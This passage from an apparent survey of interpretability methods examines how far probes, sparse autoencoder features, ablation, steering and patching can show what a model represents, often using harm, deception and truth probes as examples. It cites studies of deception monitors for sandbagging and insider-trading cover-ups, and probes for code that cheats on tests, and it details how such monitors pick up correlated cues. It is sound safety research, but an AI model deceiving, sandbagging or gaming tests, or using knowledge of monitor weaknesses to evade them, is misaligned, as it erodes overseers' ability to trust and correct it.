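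Subtraction also goes too far if it removes a feature that is part of what the concept means. If a researcher subtracts "unmarried" and "man" from the activations, a probe for bachelors has nothing left to find. Similarly, subtracting the mismatch between assertion and belief removes lying itself. A probe that finds nothing after subtraction therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the concept. Which features to subtract depends on what the concept means, and that can't be determined by regression. For harm, a researcher can subtract weapon vocabulary but not "would help someone hurt others", because that is part of what harm means.

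### Rewriting a probe as a sum of features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for correlated features without listing them in advance. In an autoencoder's sum, each feature direction dᵢ is multiplied by how active that feature is, fᵢ, and a constant c and an error e make up the rest of the activation. A probe's score splits up in the same way:

w · h = Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · c + w · e

Each feature contributes its activity times its alignment with the probe's direction to the probe's score. Suppose a harm probe gives the news report about rifles a score of 1.2, and 0.9 of that comes from a feature that is active on firearms. The researcher could then see that vocabulary caused the false alarm.

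Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on the features themselves, using 113 datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best feature was active on mentions of living rooms and had an AUROC of 0.99, so it matched the true concept. The AUROC still fell to 0.64 on French translations, because the feature responded only to the English phrase.

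Another task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that they could have found this shortcut without an autoencoder, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation.

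Feature descriptions, usually written by another language model, can be wrong. One feature identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dictionary may also favour correlated cues over the concept itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that many supposed reasoning features were better explained as linguistic correlates of reasoning. Their theoretical analysis suggests this happens because the pressure to use few features favours a simple, stable cue over a process that varies from case to case. Deception probably varies at least as much, so a decomposition might turn up cue words even if the model represents deception itself.

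Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the error term can contain most of what a probe uses. For a probe that detects code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the score. Removing the 50 features that best reproduced the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones, so those features would have explained little about the actual probe.

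The list can also depend on arbitrary settings. Tiwari and colleagues trained two logistic regressions to detect truth, one with a strong penalty on large weights and one without. Both were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but they shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. Even a stable list describes the probe rather than the model. For another truth probe, only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with its direction were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

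### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) showed that a person who inspects the features can sometimes separate two concepts that always occur together in the training data.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. In a method they called SHIFT, they identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, read texts on which each was active, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The classifier then matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0%.

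In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two larger models. The table gives accuracy on profession.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Removed, then classifier retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
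| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

On the Gemma models, removing the gender features helped little until the researchers retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. Presumably the original classifier gave little weight to profession, and retraining without them forced it to use the remaining features. Two simpler methods were nearly as accurate, at 90% to 95%.

The example is also easier than it looks. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training gives 93.7% accuracy on Pythia-70M, without an autoencoder. Removing only the 10 gender features that the autoencoder finds in the initial word vectors gives 85.6%, close to the result for all 55. Gender in a biography depends on a handful of words, so success here is little evidence that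 SHIFT could remove, for instance, compliance from a deception probe. Unlike deleting words, though, SHIFT can reveal a correlation nobody suspected.

Attempts to turn the example into an automatic benchmark have had problems. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that whether a biased probe learns gender or profession depends on the model and even on the batch size. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on the benchmark sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained, so a barely trained autoencoder could score higher than a fully trained one.

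### Choosing which directions a probe may use

Researchers may be able to make a probe rely less on correlated features without identifying those features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes whitening the activations before training, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated. Maximum-margin training favours features with a large spread, and whitening removes that advantage. The paper reports substantial gains on several benchmarks.

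Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted the probe more directly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested them on other datasets. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.71 when the model had to report on its own insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging.

They then took the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which these activations vary most. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on part of a target dataset, but they fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. With about 15 components, the AUROC on the rest of the target data reached 0.93 for insider trading and 0.83 for sandbagging. The role-play data were therefore enough to fit a probe that transferred, provided something else ruled out the wrong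 directions. A probe using the components with the largest weights in a role-play-trained probe transferred no better than the ordinary probe.

This search needs labelled examples from the target dataset, which a monitor for unfamiliar deception wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play examples at both extremes of each component, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and 19 components received it in both of two runs. A probe on those 19 reached 0.88 on insider trading and 0.66 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search.

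It's doubtful that these components represent deception. One contrasts denying something with giving details, and another picks up the hedged, defensive wording of a press office. Honest people deny things too, so these look like correlated features that several datasets happen to share. No component appeared in the searches for all three of the paper's target datasets. This is some evidence against a single deception subspace, though such a search can choose almost arbitrarily between similar components. The study also covers only one model and one training set, and it didn't test whether the model uses the components.

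### Up to a hundred directions for deception

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) measured how many directions predict deception. Models wrote arguments for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a linear probe told the two apart with over 90% accuracy on the best model. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This procedure, iterative null-space projection, found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

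Boxo and colleagues present this as a check that their probes detect deception rather than correlated features, but the count can't show that. The model may store the same information about deception in many places, or there may be many correlated features. Arguments for wrong answers may be vaguer, cite less evidence or sound more insistent, and each of these differences could have its own direction.

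Removing a probe's direction and training a new probe can also find more than one direction for a single variable. Suppose an activation has two entries, z + n and n, where z is 1 for deceptive arguments and −1 for honest ones, and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives z. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the entries, z + 2n, which a new probe can still use to predict z better than chance.

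If the researcher had removed the difference of means instead, only n would have remained, and the second probe would have failed. In general, removing the difference of means makes the two classes' averages equal, so a linear probe can detect essentially nothing after one round, however many copies of the concept the model has. The number of rounds needed before probes fail therefore depends partly on how researchers fit them.

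A mixture of all three explanations most likely accounts for the 20 to 100 directions. Running confounder tests on each direction separately would help distinguish the explanations. If the fortieth direction still separated deceptive arguments from sincere mistakes written in the same style, that would suggest redundancy. If one direction failed when honest arguments were vague and another failed when they were insistent, the probes would have been detecting correlated features.

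## Ablation: removing the direction a probe has found

Confounder tests and subtraction show which features a probe responds to, but not whether the model uses them. Researchers can test this by ablation, removing the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. If a model stops refusing harmful requests once the direction is removed, the direction seems to have contributed to the refusals. But the output can also change when the model never used the concept, and a model that relies on the concept can still give the same output after the removal.

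### What a projection removes

The simplest kind of removal is a projection. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here h · u is how far the activation h extends along u, and the formula subtracts the part of h along u. Suppose h = (3, 1) and a harm probe has the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Then h · u = 4/√2 and the part along u is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (1, −1), for which the probe reads 0.

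Suppose the first entry represents harm and the second weapon vocabulary, each positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. The probe weights them equally because they usually occurred together in its training data. If the model refuses whenever the first entry is positive, it refuses before and after the removal. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use harm, although its refusals depend only on harm.

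Now suppose the model refuses whenever the second entry is positive, regardless of harm. The same removal changes that entry from 1 to −1, so the model stops refusing. This time the researcher might conclude that the model uses harm, which is also wrong. Removing harm's own direction, (1, 0), would have left the activation at (0, 1), and the researcher would have reached the right conclusion in both cases.

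### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made ablation into a systematic test of whether a model uses a property. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words.

One projection is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the property again in the remaining representation. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative null-space projection, which repeats the removal with a new probe each round. Boxo and colleagues later used the same method to count deception directions. For a property with 12 labels, each round removes up to 12 directions.

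Removing hundreds of directions could damage any model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random removal caused counts as evidence that BERT used the property. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and with no directions removed it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
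|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues' probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. However, six properties are too few to establish much, and the damage always increased with the number of directions removed. They therefore declined to rank the properties by importance.

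The random control can also become uninformative when the procedure removes most of the activation. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word from BERT, the procedure removed 820 directions for grammatical relations from an activation with 768 entries. Word prediction accuracy fell to 4.67% with both targeted and random removal, presumably because almost nothing was left of the activation.

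The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it uses part of speech than the size of its drop in accuracy. After the researchers removed the 12 part-of-speech tags in the hidden-word version, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. A model that had lost part-of-speech information would make mistakes like these, whereas general damage would not favour them. Harding requires this kind of predicted failure as evidence of use.

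*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tests BERT on a task that it can't do without encoding grammatical number. To complete "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to predict "goes" rather than "go" because "boy" is singular. Null-space projection gave strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number to do this. It also showed that BERT encodes number in separate directions for nouns and verbs, even though a single probe trained on both could extract nearly all the information. So a probe that works on several kinds of input may combine several encodings, and the same could be true of a probe that detects several kinds of deception.

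It is harder to find such a task for harm. Refusal is the obvious candidate, but a model could refuse most harmful requests by reacting to trigger words.

### Removing a concept with the least change

Null-space projection often removes far more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

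One half of the proof assumes that the classes have equal average activations. Because the probe's score is linear, its average is then also the same for every class. For a convex loss, such as the log loss used in logistic regression, replacing each class's scores with their average can't increase the expected loss. This replacement gives every input the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

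Many edits make the averages equal. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average. With two classes, its formula reduces to:

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · d)] d

Here d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and w is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE therefore measures the concept along w but moves the activation along d, whereas an ordinary projection uses a single direction for both.

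In the earlier example, the entries are z + n and n, where z is the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe is (1, −1), but the difference of means lies along (1, 0).

| Removal | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Projection along the probe's direction | (n + z/2, n + z/2) |
| Projection along the difference of means | (0, n) |
| LEACE | (n, n) |

Projecting out the difference of means also removes the unrelated variation from the first entry, which the model might need, while LEACE removes only the concept.

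LEACE is not guaranteed to remove nonlinear information. In the earlier example of belief and assertion, lies and honest answers have the same average activation, so LEACE would remove nothing. A later layer could still compute whether belief and assertion differ.

The paper also applies LEACE at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't easily rebuild the concept. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise method raised it to 3.24. That is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequency alone, so the method must also have caused damage unrelated to parts of speech. LEACE can cause such damage too, since it left three of the four Pythia models worse than their word-frequency baseline.

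### Amnesic probing with more precise removal

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six original experiments and compared null-space projection with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes one difference of means for each label. LEACE and mean projection removed at most 45 directions, while null-space projection removed 240 to 779. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

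| Property | Null-space projection | Random control for null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than null-space projection did, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the more precise methods, removing a property always lowered accuracy more than the random control did, which left accuracy at about 94%.

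The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points in the original study and only 7 with LEACE. The choice of method also affects where a property seems to matter. In the *LEACE* paper's own experiments on BERT, removing parts of speech had the largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with null-space projection.

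The random control is weaker for precise methods, because deleting 12 random directions out of 768 has little effect, whereas LEACE removes directions along which the activations differ systematically. A stricter control would remove equally prominent directions associated with a different property.

### Damage to features the model does use

Kumar and colleagues prove that null-space projection can damage a model that doesn't use the concept. Their earlier lemma shows that a probe tends to put some weight on correlated features. If it does, projecting out its direction mixes the concept with those features, as in the example where (3, 1) became (1, −1). Later rounds can't reverse this, because a projection discards information. If the probe relies entirely on correlated features, the first round damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Every round that finds a new direction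 shortens the activation, so enough rounds can remove everything.

They tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. A correct removal would have left their accuracy unchanged. Instead, removing the negation concept from a contradiction classifier reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

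Stopping early is not a reliable remedy. In one test, the researchers removed sentence length from a classifier that looks for number words, using data in which the two labels agreed 80% of the time. The classifier had previously ignored sentence length, but the removal made it depend on it. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

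A random control wouldn't reveal this error, because random directions rarely align with the features that the classifier needs. LEACE doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose harm and weapon vocabulary are two entries, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.8 in the data used to fit the removal. LEACE then changes (a, b) to (0, b − 0.8a). In a harmful request with a weapon word, the weapon entry falls from 1 to 0.2. If the model refuses whenever that entry exceeds 0.5, it stops refusing these requests, although it never used the harm entry.

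If researchers fit LEACE on data in which the two features are uncorrelated, the activation becomes (0, b), which leaves the weapon entry unchanged. Balanced data can therefore be as important for ablation as for training a probe.

### When removal has no effect

A model may still use a concept even if removing the direction a probe has found doesn't change the model's behavior. The model might have two copies of a harm variable and refuse if either is positive, so deleting one copy would make no difference. Later layers might also rebuild the concept, or the removal might have missed the directions the model uses.

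Elazar and colleagues observed this kind of rebuilding in BERT. When they removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Null-space projection removes only linear information, so later layers may have recovered the tags from what remained. BERT recovered much less in the hidden-word version, where probes on later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate after a removal from the second layer.

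Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested removal on a task where they knew which properties determine the correct answer. Their models judged whether one sentence implies another that differs in one noun phrase. "Ann owns a dog" implies "Ann owns an animal", but "Ann doesn't own a dog" doesn't imply "Ann doesn't own an animal". The answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the context, such as a negation, reverses the direction of the inference.

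In one version of RoBERTa, a probe identified the relation between the phrases with 81% accuracy. Null-space projection lowered the probe's accuracy by 40 points but left the model's accuracy on the task almost unchanged, at about 80%. Removing both properties together made no difference either. Even removing the correct answer itself lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The removal didn't always fail, though, since removing the answer lowered the accuracy of a differently trained version by 16.5 points.

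Rozanova and colleagues removed the directions just before the model's final classifier, so no later transformer layers could have restored the information. They suggest that the activations were highly redundant and that the procedure removed too few directions. The final classifier may also have used nonlinear information. They describe this classifier as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classifier includes a nonlinear step.

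They then tried the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes had found and deleting everything else. Accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer or for both properties together, and almost as steeply for the relation between the phrases. Directions for the type of context helped little more than random ones. These results fit the task better than the removal results did, but in some samples three random directions were enough to match the full model, so a single random control could be misleading.

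This casts doubt on the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. The phrase-boundary properties also had only two labels, and the procedure removed few directions for them.

### Completeness and selectivity

A good removal is complete, leaving nothing of the target concept, and selective, leaving everything else unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.) *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which test whether the target and other properties are still detectable after an intervention.

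In the opening example, removing the probe's direction leaves some information about harm and removes some about weapon vocabulary. Suppose harm (a) and weapon vocabulary (b) each equal 1 or −1 and are uncorrelated in the validation data. After the removal, the activation contains only half their difference, (a − b)/2, so a validation probe can identify each of them 75% of the time. A complete removal of harm would lower the accuracy for harm to 50%, and a selective one would leave the accuracy for weapon vocabulary at 100%.

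Davies and Khakzar note that a more powerful, nonlinear intervention may remove a concept more completely but is also more likely to damage other representations. It is then hard to tell whether the removal or the damage changed the model's behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* found that linear interventions were more reliable in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. At every layer, changing a property to a different value was more reliable than removing it. This may be because models normally represent a noun as singular or plural, not as having no number at all.

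Validation probes have the same weakness as other probes. If harm and weapon vocabulary are strongly correlated in the validation data, researchers can't use a probe to determine which one the intervention removed.

### A persona from the year 1500

Ghosh (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its truth directions. The study, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in November.

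Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also shifted towards "true". A plausible explanation is that the persona changed what the models represented as true, and that this changed their answers.

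Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave it at about 57%. Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. This probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar for full-sentence answers and for personas added by fine-tuning.

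Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and the study covers only linear probes. The models could produce the persona's answers almost as well without these directions. They may still use the directions normally, because another copy of the same information could have replaced them after the ablation.

The shift in the probes' scores is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect what the persona believes or what the model is about to say, as in von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests. A fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used truth probes and behavioural tests and found that models internalise a persona's beliefs to very different degrees. A truth probe's response to one persona prompt may therefore not hold for a model that acquired its persona in another way.

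### Directions that detect a behaviour but don't control it

Researchers often validate a direction by showing that it detects a behaviour and that adding it to the activations changes the behaviour. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause a change, but testing whether the behaviour depends on it requires removing it. One researcher argued in an April 2026 forum post that safety researchers should require both tests.

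The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The researcher found directions by difference of means and by logistic regression, then checked whether removing each direction reduced the behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Increased it by 3 points | Reduced it |
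| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four training checkpoints |

The post states that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its results give an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance level, for the difference-of-means direction on Mistral. That direction neither detected nor controlled the behaviour, so it is not an example of detection without control. The post also refers to four model families, but these results cover only three.

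Neither method of finding a direction was consistently better, so a failed removal may reflect how the researcher chose the direction more than it reflects the model. According to the post, the difference of means for Gemma had picked up a correlated feature, such as the formality of the prompts. When the researcher corrected for this, the removal produced a decrease of 17 points instead of an increase of 3. The original direction would have passed as a good refusal probe on the researcher's own test data, even though it partly measured something else.

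### What an ablation can establish

Even a perfect ablation tests only whether the model uses the removed direction, not whether the probe read out a concept the model encodes or reconstructed it from correlated features. If a model refuses requests because they contain weapon vocabulary, removing a harm direction that the probe reconstructed from that vocabulary may well stop the refusals. Researchers therefore also need confounder tests.

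| Result of the ablation | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The output gets worse, but no more than after removing random directions | No conclusion about the concept | The model may or may not use it |
| The output gets worse than in the random control, but validation probes for other properties fail too | The model uses something in the removed directions | The damage may come entirely from the other properties |
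| The output changes as predicted, and the known correlated features survive | The model probably uses the concept | An unidentified correlated feature may be responsible |
| Nothing changes, but new probes still find the concept in this layer or a later one | No conclusion about use | The removal may have been incomplete, or later layers may have restored the concept |
| Nothing changes after removal at every layer, and new linear probes find nothing | The model doesn't need a linear encoding of the concept for this task | It may use a nonlinear encoding, or use the concept in other tasks |
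| Adding a direction changes the behaviour, but removing it doesn't | The direction can influence the behaviour, which doesn't depend on it alone | The model may represent the concept along other directions |

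## Steering and patching: changing the concept and watching the output

Besides removing a concept from a model by ablation, researchers can insert one. They add a probe's direction to the activations (steering), or copy part of an activation from another input (patching), and check whether the output changes as it would if the text had contained the concept. If adding a harm direction makes a model refuse to give a cake recipe, the direction affects refusals, but the model may not be treating the recipe as harmful.

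### What a push along a direction can show

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is the direction and α scales it. If steering produces a behaviour, that shows d can cause the behaviour, but the model may not normally depend on d to produce it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the original language, so the direction seems to be one part of a broader representation.

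Steering is also a poor way to distinguish a concept from its correlates. Suppose an activation has a harm entry and a weapon-vocabulary entry, each equal to 1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the data. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests is then (2, 1.6). Adding it to the activation for a harmless request without weapon words changes that activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 0.6). Both entries are now positive, so the model refuses whether its refusals depend on the harm entry being positive or the weapon entry being positive.

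A large push makes this problem worse. Suppose the directions for harm and weapon vocabulary overlap slightly, so that moving an activation 10 units along the weapon direction also moves it 2 units along the harm direction. The model refuses when the activation is above 0 on the harm direction, and a cake recipe is at −1. A push of 2 units along the weapon direction leaves the recipe at −0.6, but a push of 10 units takes it to 1, and the model refuses. If researchers increase α until the output changes, they can mistake a direction only faintly related to harm for a harm direction. A push that large may also produce activations that no real text would, and the later layers' response to those is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

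Even moderate steering doesn't identify a unique direction. If a direction n has no effect on the later layers, then steering with d and with d + n has the same effect, although probes along the two would give different scores. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two models, many geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way. The change was therefore not evidence that a particular vector represented the trait.

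Steering that has no effect isn't conclusive either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in a layer but not aligned with the model's output. Steering on them did nothing in that layer and worked only in late layers, such as layer 22 of a Gemma model.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching doesn't require the researcher to choose a steering strength, because both activations come from real text. The researcher runs the model on input A and stores an activation. They then run it on input B, replace the activation at the same place with the stored one, and run the remaining layers. If the output moves towards A's, that place carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

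Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where Llama 2 13B might represent truth. The model read two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then had to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Copying the activation at the city's name moved the answer towards TRUE, probably because it changed which city the model was considering. Copying late-layer activations at the last token had the same effect, because they already encoded the answer. Activations at the end of the statement and its full stop also moved the answer, and these are the best candidates for representing the statement's truth. A successful patch therefore shows that an activation affects the answer, but not what the activation represents.

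Pairs of inputs should therefore differ only in the concept. This is hard to do for harm, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" removes an alarming word along with the harm. A better pair might put the same request for help opening a lock after either "I've locked myself out" or "My neighbours are away this week". Neither version contains an alarming word.

To test a direction rather than a place, researchers patch only along that direction. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is:

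h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The part of the activation at right angles to v keeps its value from input B. Researchers can take v from a probe or search for it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as if a chosen variable had changed. Since DAS optimises for this effect, success on the examples used in the search is not independent evidence that v carries the variable.

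### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use the direction. For the patch to succeed, the activation along the direction has to differ between the two inputs, and changing it has to change the output. A direction can meet both requirements by combining a part that varies with the input but has no effect on later layers with a dormant part that could change the output but stays constant on real inputs.

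They illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as:

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although h₃ still holds 1.

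The same direction would make a perfect probe for x, because h₁ always equals x. The direction can therefore both detect x and control the output, even though the network normally uses neither of its components. So successful probing and steering don't establish that a model uses a direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers used DAS to search two parts of layer 8, the MLP's hidden units and the residual stream, for a direction that carries this information. Earlier research had found no significant role for this MLP in the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect.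 The researchers could therefore remove the part of a direction that lies in those dimensions and patch along the rest.

| Patch | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
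| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the log-odds of the correct name over the other name, so a 100% fall would bring the average to zero. Replacing the whole MLP activation didn't weaken the preference, but patching along one direction in it nearly halved it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, whereas the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same change. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so training can't have produced them.

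### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They describe such directions as an ordinary part of how networks distribute information. They argue that even the obviously correct direction in the small network, h₃ alone, fails the test. If one removes the part of that direction that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

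That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one line through the space of hidden values. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the correct direction here. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction in the small network artificial, since rotating the axes swaps the roles of the two directions. Their case for an illusion in real models depends on treating components such as the MLP and the attention heads as meaningful units.

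The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly over 90% of the time. They also point out that log-odds can mislead, because they fall by about half when the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components this strong would together switch the answer.

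In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that change which fact a model recalls, using one pair of facts for each search. Wu and colleagues object that a direction found this way may simply force the model to give the other input's answer. They recommend searching on many examples and testing on different ones.

Despite their disagreement, both groups found a direction in the residual stream at layer 8 that switched at least 70% of answers, and both found very little in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because information has to pass through it to get from one layer to the next. Most harm and deception probes read the residual stream, so they are less exposed to this illusion. But a residual-stream direction can still combine a part that detects a concept with a different part that affects the output.

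### Truth and likely text

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark combined several of these methods to find out whether truth probes detect truth or just likely text. True statements are usually more likely than false ones. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability under Llama 2 70B was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for Spanish translations. Negation reverses the correlation, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. For the negated versions of the two datasets, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89.

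The researchers also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth were opposed. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. This is good evidence that the models linearly encode something besides likelihood that is related to truth.

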